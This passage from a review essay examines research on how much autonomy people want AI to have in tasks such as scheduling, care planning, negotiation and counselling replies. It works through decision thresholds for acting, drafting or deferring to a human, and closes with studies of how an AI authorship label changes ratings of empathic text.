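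Respondents who wanted at least a little AI involvement then described how the AI should do the task. One researcher sorted 2,156 usable answers into overlapping groups. In 66.2% of the answers, the respondent wanted the AI to help, suggest or work alongside them, and in 48.0% they wanted it to do the task itself. About a quarter included both.

The level of autonomy people described depended heavily on the task. For support with emotional distress, 91.9% of answers described assistive or collaborative help, as did 90.0% for coping strategies. One respondent wanted "a sounding board" for looking at problems in new ways. For scheduling appointments, 76.8% of answers described an AI that acts by itself, as did 70.4% for translation.

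These percentages are less exact than they look because, on average, fewer than 60 people saw each task. The 91.9% also excludes everyone who wanted no AI, nearly a third of cases in mental health, so it describes only the preferences of people who were already open to using it. Because the groups overlap, the remaining 8.1% did not necessarily want the AI to take over. Still, the contrast with scheduling is large enough that a bigger survey would probably show it too.

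Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of a task and a human keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any. The evidence that this is a general preference is thin, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or a right to override. Some respondents may have taken that right for granted. Others may not have thought about it, because they were asked how the AI should do the task, not who should decide.

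### Managers and the conversations they keep

*Delegating (or not) to machines*, by Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, reports four preregistered studies, with 2,507 participants in total, on handing a manager's conversations with employees to AI. The AI talks to employees on the manager's behalf, with no manager present, rather than helping the manager write.

The researchers expected managers to hesitate to delegate conversations to AI for two reasons, both based on what people expect of someone in charge. Managers are supposed to show care, and sending a machine could suggest that an employee isn't worth the manager's time. They are also supposed to be in control, and an AI that holds its own conversations may word things in ways they wouldn't.

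In the first study, 206 managers considered an AI that would regularly contact their staff for feedback. On average, they would use it 44% of the time and ask in person otherwise. The researchers counted this as reluctance because it was below 50%. That reading is harsh, because 50% is not a neutral point and a manager who would hand over 44% of these conversations is hardly refusing. Opinions also varied widely, and 16.5% would never use the AI. The managers' reasons are more informative than the average. When they explained why they would not use the AI in some situations, 52.9% mentioned showing care and 28.2% mentioned control. The most common reason for using it was convenience.

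The second study tested both motives by changing the AI. Its participants, 1,199 adults who were mostly employed but not necessarily managers, imagined running a team of 20. They read an AI-written reply to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Some saw a warm reply and others an efficient, distant one. The researchers also told some participants that managers could fully customise the AI and others that managers could not.

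| What participants learned about the AI | Share of communication they would give it |
|---|---|
| Warm reply | 31.7% |
| Distant reply | 21.6% |
| Manager has full control | 28.9% |
| Manager has limited control | 24.3% |

Warmth made about twice as much difference as control, and each helped regardless of the other. But even with the warm version, participants wanted to handle more than two-thirds of the communication themselves. Raveendhran and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may be inflated, because the descriptions were blunt enough for participants to guess what the researchers were looking for.

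The third study tested whether managers are reluctant to send anyone in their place or only AI. It offered 302 managers either an AI assistant or a human executive assistant for routine messages such as schedule changes and project timelines. Managers would use the human 48.8% of the time and the AI 41.3%. Raveendhran and colleagues conclude that the reluctance is specific to AI. Part of it clearly is, but managers would also have handled about half of the communication themselves even with a competent human assistant, a much bigger effect than the extra 7.5 points for AI.

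Managers thought using the AI would convey less care than using the human assistant, and this explained part of the gap. They expected about the same control with either, so control did not explain the gap. The researchers plausibly suggest that a manager gives up control by sending anybody, but a human stand-in can still convey some of the manager's concern. However, the questionnaire on control was new and may not have measured control well.

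The fourth study came closest to a real choice. The researchers told 599 managers that they would lead an online team of six and had to collect the members' feedback on several topics. For each topic, the managers could have an AI call everyone on Zoom and take notes, or make the calls themselves. They learned only afterwards that there was no team. They chose the AI for 71% of operational topics, such as deadlines and how to divide the work, and for 31% of sensitive topics, which were bullying, verbal aggression and mistreatment because of someone's identity. In a separate group of 201 managers, the sensitive topics had raised concern about showing care much more than concern about control.

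This is good evidence that the same person will delegate one conversation and keep another, a distinction that formal delegation rules try to spell out. Managers still gave the AI nearly a third of the conversations about bullying and abuse. Some may have wanted to save time, and others may have thought people would speak more freely to a machine. Raveendhran and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed more to technology and worried less about being judged.

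None of the four studies included the employees' perspective. They tested managers' wish to *signal* care, which concerns how the manager comes across, and an employee might value a private way to report bullying more than a visibly caring boss. Managers may also be wrong about how employees would react, which experiments on disclosed AI use can test.

### An AI that would speak for a patient

Managers can always have the conversation themselves, but patients who have lost the capacity to decide need someone to speak for them, and may have no one to ask. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) explores whether an AI could stand in. The researchers built a prototype for advance care planning, called ACPAgent, and tried it in four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over. Most had seen a life-limiting illness in someone close to them, and six had been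 seriously ill themselves. Six could not name a person they would trust to decide for them.

Participants first recorded what mattered in their daily lives and what they wanted from care, such as avoiding suffering or not being a burden. They also rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. Then they worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. In each, they chose whether they would want CPR, the emergency attempt to restart a stopped heart. After choosing, they saw what ACPAgent recommended and why, and they could correct it before the next round. The software simulated "training" by adding their latest answers to the next prompt for GPT-4o, an existing language model.

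Participants agreed with ACPAgent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. This overstates how well ACPAgent predicted their wishes, because they had read its reasoning before agreeing, and in nine of the 65 cases they had first chosen the opposite. ACPAgent matched their original choice in 56 cases, about 75%. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies got patients' wishes wrong about a third of the time. ACPAgent did somewhat better than that, but it worked from preferences participants had typed in minutes earlier, whereas a family member may have to rely on a conversation from years ago.

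The nine reversals may have happened because ACPAgent helped people see what their own values implied. One participant said that it gave her words for what she was feeling. But people may instead have given up what they wanted because ACPAgent argued fluently. The study can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters a great deal for a proxy because an unconscious patient, unlike someone at a workshop, can't object or change their mind again.

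One woman's answers most clearly show Sim and Choo's distinction between *my* decision and the *right* decision. She knew CPR often fails but still chose it in most scenarios, because she wanted her children to know somebody had tried. Her husband had died, and she thought the guilt of those left behind mattered more than her own outcome. An AI that considered only her chances of recovery might well recommend against CPR.

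Other participants seemed to want the right decision, as if each scenario had a correct answer. They asked for forecasts of their pain, costs and prospects that no doctor or computer could reliably provide. An AI that offered such forecasts anyway would be dangerous, because people might defer to made-up numbers instead of making their own choice.

A person's own decisions can also change. Nine of the 15 people changed at least one preference during a single session, usually about their goals or what they would endure, and several expected their priorities to shift with age. One liked the idea of an AI "buddy" that would grow older with her, but worried about a system that never stopped learning. A fixed record may be out of date when someone needs it, while a system that keeps updating may act on preferences the patient never approved.

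The participants disagreed most about how much authority the AI should have. One would rather trust the AI than relatives who wanted her kept alive at any cost, or doctors who she believed had to attempt CPR. Another agreed with ACPAgent in four of the five scenarios but still insisted that a bot could not make such a painful decision. A third trusted it because she had trained it, but wanted a human witness to the process. The study had only 15 participants, so it can show this range of views but not how common each one is. In Singapore, the law does not require doctors to follow a care plan or an appointed proxy's instructions on resuscitation, so giving an AI the final say would require new legislation as well as better software.

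### Consequential work in ordinary chats

The findings so far depend on what people expect to want in imagined situations, and their behaviour may differ. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's chat website, Claude.ai, over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. Anthropic used a language model to label each one using the researchers' definitions, and gave them the totals.

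The labels described the stakes of each task, based on whether the user could undo the result, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. About a third of the conversations had no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 44% were "consequential", such as an email to a client that needs careful wording, and 12% were "high-stakes", such as a contract or a regulatory filing. Together, these two groups make up about 37% of all conversations.

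People bring serious work to AI, but they usually keep the lead. In 72% of conversations, the human was labelled as leading and the AI as assisting, while in only 18% was the AI labelled as working alone or nearly alone. The AI worked alone or nearly alone in 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance, compared with 58.7% of those about slide presentations. Similarly, people in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted help with sensitive matters and were more willing to let an AI finish routine ones by itself. The comparison is limited because the sample excluded Anthropic's products for more independent AI work, and people who use a chat window have already chosen a format in which they must keep typing.

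Users also put in more effort as the stakes rose. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and requests became more precise. The share of users who accepted the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%, while the share who substantially reworked it rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones.

At the highest stakes, however, reworking fell back to 52% and criticism became less common, while the share of users who mainly asked for explanations almost doubled, from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But the shift could also be sensible, since someone who doesn't understand a contract should ask what it means before changing it. The totals don't show whether oversight weakened, and they leave out any editing people did after closing the chat.

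The labels may be inaccurate. The researchers refined each definition on ten conversations from a different dataset until the model's labels, which were 56% accurate at first, all matched their own. Perfect agreement on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence that the model labeled a quarter of a million others accurately.

The definition of stakes is a bigger problem for relational work, because it gives weight to large audiences and to financial, legal or safety consequences. A message to an estranged sister has one reader and usually none of those consequences, so the model could easily have labelled it trivial even if it mattered greatly to the writer. The finding that people take more care when more is at stake may therefore hold for contracts and client emails but not for apologies.

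## Matching the AI's autonomy to the situation

The same manager may delegate a conversation about deadlines but handle one about bullying personally, so an AI with a fixed level of autonomy will often do too much or too little. An AI that adapts can choose at any moment to stay silent, make a suggestion, draft a message for approval, act on its own, or hand the matter to a person.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that offer help unasked, and treats silence, asking, assisting and acting as options in a single decision. A designer who thinks this way has to show why each interruption is better than silence. Waiting can also help, because the user's next sentence may show what they want.

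### When to act on a guess

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out a rule for acting under uncertainty. The rule guided LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

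Call this probability *p*. If the user wants the action, acting brings a gain *B* compared with doing nothing. If the user doesn't want it, acting brings a loss *C* compared with doing nothing. Acting is better on average when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

$$pB > (1-p)C$$

Solving for *p* gives the threshold *p\**, above which the system should act:

$$p > p^* = \frac{C}{C+B}$$

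Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so any units will do. The numbers in the next two illustrations are invented.

Suppose a colleague asks to move a meeting, and the AI could accept the new time. An unwanted reply does 2 units of harm, because the user has to write again to correct it, and a wanted reply brings 3 units of benefit. The AI should reply if the probability that the user wants it to is above 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, so it should reply even if it thinks the user is slightly more likely not to want it.

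Illustration 2 is a condolence note. A friend's father has died, and the AI could send a note in the user's name. Suppose an unwanted note does 18 units of harm, since it might misdescribe the father or leave the friend feeling brushed off. A wanted note has a benefit of 2 units, because it saves the user a few minutes of writing. The AI should then send the note only if it is more than 18/(18 + 2) = 90% sure that the note is wanted. If it is 85% sure, sending the note gives 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 18 = −1 on average, so it should not send it.

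Horvitz also considered asking the user first. Asking usually does less harm than acting if the user doesn't want the action, and less good if the user does. Drafting a message for approval involves the same trade-off. Suppose a scheduling draft is worth 2 if the user wants it and −0.5 if not, while a condolence draft is worth 1 if wanted and −1 if not. The AI now has two thresholds, one between staying silent and drafting and one between drafting and sending.

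| | Stay silent | Draft for approval | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling reply | *p* below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | above 0.6 |
| Condolence note | *p* below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.94 | above 0.94 |

The same formula gives the upper threshold when applied to the extra risk and gain of sending rather than only drafting. For the scheduling reply, sending risks an extra 1.5 for an extra gain of 1, so the threshold is 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6. In both cases, sending is harder to justify when drafting is an option, because a draft brings much of the benefit with a small part of the risk.

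LookOut also did less when it was less certain. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Similarly, an AI that is unsure about the condolence note could remind the user that the friend hasn't had a reply, without drafting one.

The rule needs a trustworthy estimate of *p*, which is hard to get. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a modern version of it on 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily life. They separated the probability that the user needs help from the probability that the user will accept it. The AI speaks up only if

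$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}$$

where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missing a moment when help was wanted. If the need is certain, this has the same form as Horvitz's threshold. If the need is doubtful, the threshold rises. With the condolence note's costs, it goes from 0.9 to about 0.95 when the chance of need falls to one half.

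In this test, more than half of the offers of help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unwanted, compared with 23% of those from the researchers' own small model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so newer models may make fewer unwanted offers. The test's result on thresholds will probably stay relevant for longer. When the estimates of need were unreliable, a plain threshold of 0.5 caught more of the moments when users wanted help, and raised fewer false alarms, than either of two thresholds based on costs.

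A system can check its confidence estimates on meeting requests because a busy user gets hundreds of them. The rule is hardest to apply to messages like condolence notes, where it requires the most certainty. Few people write more than a couple of these a year, so nobody can tell whether the AI is right nine times out of ten when it is "90% sure".

### When to leave the answer to a person

Horvitz's rule doesn't cover handing a case over to someone who might do better. The simplest approach is for the AI to pass on any case it is unsure about, but this ignores how well the human would do. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of an AI that is bad at recognising a type of melanoma that lacks the usual dark colour. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the patient is better off with the AI's uncertain answer. The paper therefore proposes "learning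 to defer", in which the AI learns the human's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed the idea further. In the version where every mistake counts equally and a person's time has a cost, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\big(\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}+c(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\Big]$$

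- *x* is what the AI knows about a case, and *y* is the correct answer.
- *h*(*x*) is the AI's answer, and *m* is the human's.
- *r*(*x*) is 0 if the AI answers and 1 if it defers to the human.
- *c*(*x*) is the cost of asking the human.
- **1**{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false.
- 𝔼 is the average over all cases, and *L* is the resulting average loss.

If the AI answers and is wrong, the loss is 1. If it defers, the loss is *c*(*x*) for asking the human, plus 1 if the human is wrong. The AI should therefore defer when the human's chance of being right, minus *c*(*x*), is at least as high as its own.

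Suppose a clinic's AI sorts patients' messages between the nurse, the pharmacist and the billing office. For one message, the AI has an 80% chance of choosing correctly and the receptionist has a 90% chance. If the penalty for asking the receptionist is 0.05, deferring scores 0.85 and deciding alone scores 0.80, so the AI should defer. On a busy morning the penalty might rise to 0.15, which lowers the score for deferring to 0.75, and by this calculation the AI should decide for itself. The clinic would then be relying on the AI most when its staff had the least time to notice mistakes.

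The method can benefit from a person's knowledge even when the AI lacks it. A receptionist may remember that a certain patient always writes to the wrong office, and the AI only has to learn from past decisions that the receptionist handles such messages well. Madras and colleagues add that if a decision-maker is biased against some group, the AI should defer less often on that group's cases. Their experiments used partly artificial data to imitate biased and inconsistent people, and many of Mozannar and Sontag's experts were also simulated, so the results are better evidence about the method than about any real workplace.

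### What the formulas leave out

An AI can learn to sort messages from examples with correct answers, but an apology to a partner has no correct answer (*y*) to learn from. Recipients' ratings could be used instead, but recipients can rate only the message they got, so their ratings don't show whether a different message, or the same one from someone else, would have been better.

The formula also leaves out who acts. If the AI and the user would write the same condolence note, the formula counts them as equally right or wrong, so the cost of the user's time always favours the AI. Yet the friend may value the note because the user took the time to write it. Mozannar and Sontag's general version allows any costs, so a designer could add a penalty for letting the AI write, or make *c*(*x*) negative where a person's effort is part of the value. However, nobody knows how large these adjustments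 should be.

Wheeler and colleagues suggest that delegating an activity can also make it less valuable to the user, even when the result is good. They cite research in which people who published text ghostwritten by an AI felt less ownership of it.

The most serious gap is that Horvitz's *p*, *B* and *C* all describe the user. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) illustrates the problem with a fictional 16-year-old, Alex, who has kidney disease and has to give up salty food. His doctor wants to reduce his long-term risk, his parent wants him to follow the diet, and Alex wants to eat crisps with his friends. If an app could message the parent whenever Alex broke the diet, the parent would almost certainly want the message and Alex would almost certainly not. Averaging the two probabilities would be meaningless, and weighting them means deciding whose wishes count for more,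 which is an ethical decision outside the scope of the formula.

Chung and colleagues propose leaving the final say with clinicians and patients, and adjusting the AI's autonomy to the patient's stage of development, the complexity of the task and each person's role. This is sensible for a 16-year-old, who will soon make these decisions alone, but Chung and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

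### Six features of the situation

Even without exact numbers, the formulas help a designer work out which way a change in circumstances should move the setting.

Severity raises *C*, which raises the threshold for acting. But doing nothing can also cause severe harm. Suppose a doctor has forgotten to tell a patient about a worrying test result. An unnecessary reminder takes a few seconds of the doctor's time, and a necessary one could save the patient's life, so the AI should remind the doctor even on slight evidence. It would need far stronger grounds to tell the patient without going through the doctor. A designer should therefore judge severity separately for each action, because a rule such as "less AI for serious subjects" would block both the reminder and the message to the patient. Still, people tend to think in terms of subjects. Many of the 448 software developers surveyed for *You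 Shall Not Pass!* (2026) kept AI out of mentoring and sensitive client communication altogether.

Asking a user to approve a message doesn't make it easier to take back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action and approval as a separate design choice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which grades AI agents by what they may do, includes a middle level where an agent can act without explicit approval only if someone can undo the action or a safeguard limits the damage. A calendar entry passes this test, but a message to a grieving friend does not, because the friend may remember it even after it is deleted. A designer can still make some messages reversible by delaying them, for example by holding an email in the outbox for an hour so the user can cancel it.

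Time pressure can either lower or raise the threshold for the AI to act. Horvitz points out that a user in a hurry loses more if the system does nothing, which raises *B* and lowers the threshold. But a hurried user is also less likely to catch a mistake, which raises *C* and the threshold with it. An unwanted interruption is also more disruptive to someone who is concentrating hard on something else. Time pressure is therefore a good reason for the AI to give short help that the user can check at a glance, such as a two-line summary of a client's last chat, but a much weaker reason to let it send messages.

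The user's experience creates a similar conflict. Beginners gained most from HAILEY's suggested edits, but they are also the least able to tell when a suggestion is bad. The AI should probably offer them more suggestions but have no more autonomy. Weiss advises people to delegate a task only once they have worked through it with the AI closely enough to explain how to do it, and adds that judgement is the hardest part to explain. A new counsellor hasn't yet developed that judgement, so can't explain it to the AI.

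Users' comfort is a poor substitute for their experience as a guide to how much autonomy an AI should have. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people's trust in AI before a session was related to how they felt and how well they understood the work, but not to how complete or valid the result was. The participant who was least comfortable delegating was a sceptical designer who had to rely on the AI because they lacked the expertise to do the task alone.

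The right amount of help also depends on the phase of the conversation. LookOut's users wanted time to read a message before the program offered anything, and longer messages needed more time, up to a limit. The Indian counsellors who deleted questions from early drafts also wanted the AI to wait. A copilot might stay quiet while a client explains what has happened, draft more once the talk turns to practical matters such as a clinic's opening hours, and write the case notes afterwards. But conversations can return to an earlier phase. A client may bring up the real problem just as they are about to leave, and a copilot that is still drafting goodbyes will miss it.

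The recipient's wishes should be kept out of the formula, where a large enough benefit to the user could outweigh them. Tang and colleagues offer a better model in their handling of the user's permission. Their system records which actions the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and only explicit consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter that record. Accepting fifty drafts unchanged therefore doesn't authorise the system to send messages automatically. A helpline could keep the same kind of record for its clients, so that a client who asks for no AI-written replies gets none, however good the drafts might be.

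### Fixed limits in care planning, flexibility in live support

Sim and Choo use three aspects of an AI's position in a relationship (authority, temporality and visibility) to explain why people wanted firm limits in advance care planning but flexibility in live peer support.

Authority is about both who controls a decision and who seems to. An AI with no formal power can still gain authority by sounding confident, or by expressing someone's wishes more fluently than they did. Participants in the care planning research were wary of a system that appeared to refine or reinterpret what they had said. A daughter who reads a polished statement of her mother's values at the hospital may find it hard to argue with, even if the AI added something her mother never meant.

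Temporality is about when the AI speaks and for whom, and the two settings differ most on it. In care planning, years may pass before anyone acts on a patient's recorded wishes. By then nobody can check a new interpretation with the patient, so an AI with a narrow, stable role is safer. In live peer support, the supporter can ignore a bad suggestion within seconds. The other person's needs may also change from one message to the next, so a tool that sticks to a fixed script will interrupt or fall behind.

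Visibility is how prominent the AI is. Sim and Choo report that people often found an AI supportive when it stayed in the background and offered optional suggestions when asked. A more prominent AI can feel like another participant, and people may defer to it even though nobody gave it authority. In a peer support chat, this is a reason to keep suggestions small and unobtrusive. In care planning, the AI's role has to be obvious, because relatives need to know whether they are reading the patient's own words or a summary.

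A peer support tool can be flexible without being autonomous. It can change the timing, length and content of its suggestions with every message without ever having permission to send a message itself. In care planning, fixed limits on the AI still have to allow for changes in people's wishes, which occurred in Sim and colleagues' workshops. The AI's role can stay fixed while the person updates the wishes it represents for as long as they are able. No study has compared fixed and flexible systems in either setting, so these conclusions rest on a plausible reading of what participants said.

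### Advisors, coaches and delegates in a negotiation

Most of the evidence so far favours leaving people in control, but *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which giving the AI more autonomy may have produced better results. In the study, 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, taking turns offering to swap coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help that they could use or ignore on every turn. The same language model provided all three kinds of help.

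| | What the AI did | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Recommended a move, which the player could revise | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own planned move | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | Made the move, with no veto | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. The last column shows how much the group's gain, as a share of the largest possible gain, differed from the average of 0.537 in groups without AI. Players liked the Advisor best, but only the Delegate seemed to help the group much.

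The evidence for that benefit is fairly weak. The Delegate's result would be unlikely to arise by chance on its own (p = 0.033), but correcting for three comparisons raises the p-value to 0.10. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study with the same recruitment and pay, so the researchers did not randomly assign players to AI or no AI.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players revised 29% of the offers they requested from the Advisor, lowering them more often than raising them. After hearing the Coach's comments, fewer than a third of players changed their own offer, and players deciding whether to accept someone else's offer kept to their first decision 96% of the time.

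The filter doesn't fully explain the result. Accepted trades that began with AI help were nearly as valuable in Advisor games as in Delegate games (3.20 against 3.29 on average) and about as common. Offers people made unaided differed more, averaging 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. The researchers suggest that the Delegate's good offers may have raised everybody's standards, but the Advisor's accepted offers were nearly as good and had no such effect. The researchers also acknowledge that strong players may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was giving up control. The AI also used about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to review its advice.

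Even if the Delegate's advantage is real, it may not carry over to relational work. The players traded chips with fixed values, so one deal could be measurably better than another. They were strangers identified by animal names, and they could not talk freely. Under these conditions, preferring even, one-for-one swaps only wastes money. Zhu and colleagues note that in longer relationships such offers show fairness and build trust. If two separating parents were dividing up the school holidays, a slightly inefficient offer that one of them had visibly made in good faith might be worth more than the optimal one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for letting an AI negotiate with a former spouse, although it does give good reason to doubt that human editing always improves an AI's work.

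As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues propose a "veto window" (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). The AI would queue its planned move and its reasons, and the move would go ahead unless the user stopped it in time. The researchers did not test this, and they warn that users who feel they must check every item will save little effort.

A veto window would suit the scheduling reply, because a mistake is easy to fix. It is wrong for the condolence note, because a user who doesn't respond may be at the funeral and not have seen the draft. If the user hasn't responded when the time runs out, the AI should discard the note or keep it as a draft.

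### Who changes the setting, and what can go wrong

If the right level of autonomy changes with the situation, someone has to adjust it, and users are not very good at this. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to their users. They cite Fügener and colleagues (2022), who found that people delegate poorly because they lack "metaknowledge", an accurate sense of what they do and don't know. The AI in that research delegated well to people.

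People seem to decide how much to delegate based on their opinion of the AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to let it decide, while knowing more about AI made no reliable difference. This is reasonable if their beliefs are accurate, but someone impressed by the AI's reply about travel plans could too readily trust it with a difficult letter to their sister.

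Research does not yet support letting the system decide what to delegate. Only 10 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review represent uncertainty about the human at all, mostly through crude measures such as self-reports, and only 11 follow people beyond a single episode. In relational work, the system also lacks the correct answers it would need to learn from. A user who insists on writing a clumsy condolence note may know that the AI's would read better, and their choice isn't poor delegation.

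Adaptation also makes a system harder to predict. Suppose a copilot sends routine replies by itself in calm chats but waits for approval in tense ones. A counsellor who mistakes which mode it is in may let a message go out without reviewing it, or leave a client with no answer. Zhu and colleagues call for a clear signal whenever the mode changes, but a signal won't help much if the mode changes every minute.

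Moghaddam and Alipour describe a partial solution in an imagined factory aisle that people share with robots. The rule that sets the robots' safety distance uses hysteresis, meaning that the condition for switching one way differs from the condition for switching back. A copilot could send messages on its own until its risk estimate passed 0.3, and start again only after the estimate had stayed below 0.1 for ten minutes. Staff can read and check a rule like this. According to the review, fixed rules break down when circumstances change, whereas learned ones adapt better to individuals but are harder to vouch for. A helpline should probably accept the cruder fixed rule for deciding whether to send, and limit learning to smaller matters, such as draft length.

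The system may also misread the situation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixed-Initiative Context* that a chat-based AI usually works from everything said so far, including abandoned ideas and outdated facts, and that users can't see which parts still influence it. A counsellor might tell the copilot early on that a client's husband is supportive, then learn an hour later that he is the problem. The counsellor can type a correction, but can't tell whether the earlier remark still affects the copilot's responses.

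Li and colleagues built a prototype that displays the conversation as a map, where users can switch individual messages on and off. The AI can suggest changes to the map, but they take effect only if the user approves them. This makes mistakes easier to find, but a counsellor handling three chats at once is unlikely to spend much time editing the map. The prototype would be better suited to email counselling or preparing for a difficult meeting.

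An AI that misreads the situation does less harm if the mistake can only make it more cautious. A system could therefore lower its own autonomy without asking, but need the user's agreement to raise it. The drawback is that the copilot would sometimes stop sending routine replies unnecessarily, which could leave a client waiting on a busy shift.

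## What happens when people learn that AI was involved

A client may like a counsellor's reply and then think less of it after learning that an AI copilot drafted it. To understand this reaction, researchers need to separate the effect of the words from the effect of what the reader believes about their source. They can't do this by observing ordinary use, because a service that starts using AI and tells its clients changes the text and what clients are told about its source at the same time.

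### The crossed design

Researchers solve this problem by misleading some readers. They collect texts from people and from an AI, then randomly tell each reader that a person or an AI wrote them. This gives four combinations of actual and stated source, and in two of them the stated source is false.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. Readers rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5. These were the averages in the first of two experiments:

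| | Told a person wrote it | Told an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| **An AI wrote it** | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Only the wording changes down each column. Ratings rise by 0.49 in one column and 0.39 in the other, so the AI's wording raised ratings by 0.44 points on average. Across each row, only the label changes, and ratings fall by 0.12 and 0.22, an average of 0.17. The label may matter more for one kind of text than the other (an interaction), but the difference between the two falls could be due to chance (p = 0.36).

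If every reader knows who wrote the text, AI text labeled as AI scores 3.91 and human text labeled as human scores 3.64. The AI text's lead of 0.27 is its advantage in wording (0.44) minus the label penalty (0.17). Accurate labels therefore reduce the AI text's lead, and it stays ahead only if its advantage in wording is larger than the penalty.

The label penalty in this experiment did not meet the researchers' strict 1% significance threshold (p = 0.038). Many readers had barely noticed the label, and the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 because they couldn't recall what the instructions said about authorship. In the second experiment, every page repeated the label. The AI's advice still scored 0.53 standard deviations higher, and the AI label now lowered quality ratings by 0.26 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.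 By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.) Festor and colleagues conclude that the language mattered more than the supposed author. That is fair for these readers, but they were judging advice to an imaginary friend and did not need comforting themselves.

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which participants described a difficult situation in their own lives. They later read a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, with a true or false label saying which it was. The human and AI replies were similar in length. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were true, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the AI and human replies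 made people feel equally heard, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. USC, the researchers' university, points out that the human writers had no training. A good counsellor would therefore have been harder to match.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* applied the same design to answers from doctors and ChatGPT on an online forum. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and the doctors' 2.60. Readers also rated answers higher when they believed a doctor had written them, so ChatGPT answers that readers attributed to a doctor were rated highest. A doctor who sends an AI draft under their own name without saying so creates the same situation, and the high ratings depend on patients not finding out.

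### The advantage of AI wording

Blinded studies, in which readers don't know who wrote each text, measure only the effect of the words. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 comparisons of ChatGPT with doctors and other health professionals. ChatGPT's text scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale. Of the 15 studies in the review, only two favoured the humans, both in dermatology.

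This effect is large, but it comes from ratings by onlookers, including medical students and people standing in for patients. They judged only text, so a doctor's tone of voice or patience in the room could not affect the ratings. Some of the human texts were also a weak comparison. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, another review, describes a comparison in which clinicians found 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic and only 4.6% of the doctors'. The questions came from an online forum, so the 4.6% figure probably reflects how doctors write to strangers there more than how they treat their own patients.

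APS Observer's *Teaching*, a column on recent psychological research, reports that AI text has outscored even people trained to be supportive, such as crisis line responders. Mark Thornton, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, compares how AI produces such text to averaging many people's guesses. A model trained on many attempts to comfort someone produces roughly what those attempts have in common, without the lapses of one tired person. If he is right, the same process may also cause the repetition that counsellors at the Indian helpline complained about.

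### The penalty for an AI label

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes two opposing effects. People rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but they rate text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which accompanies the review, treats the effects of the wording and the authorship label separately.

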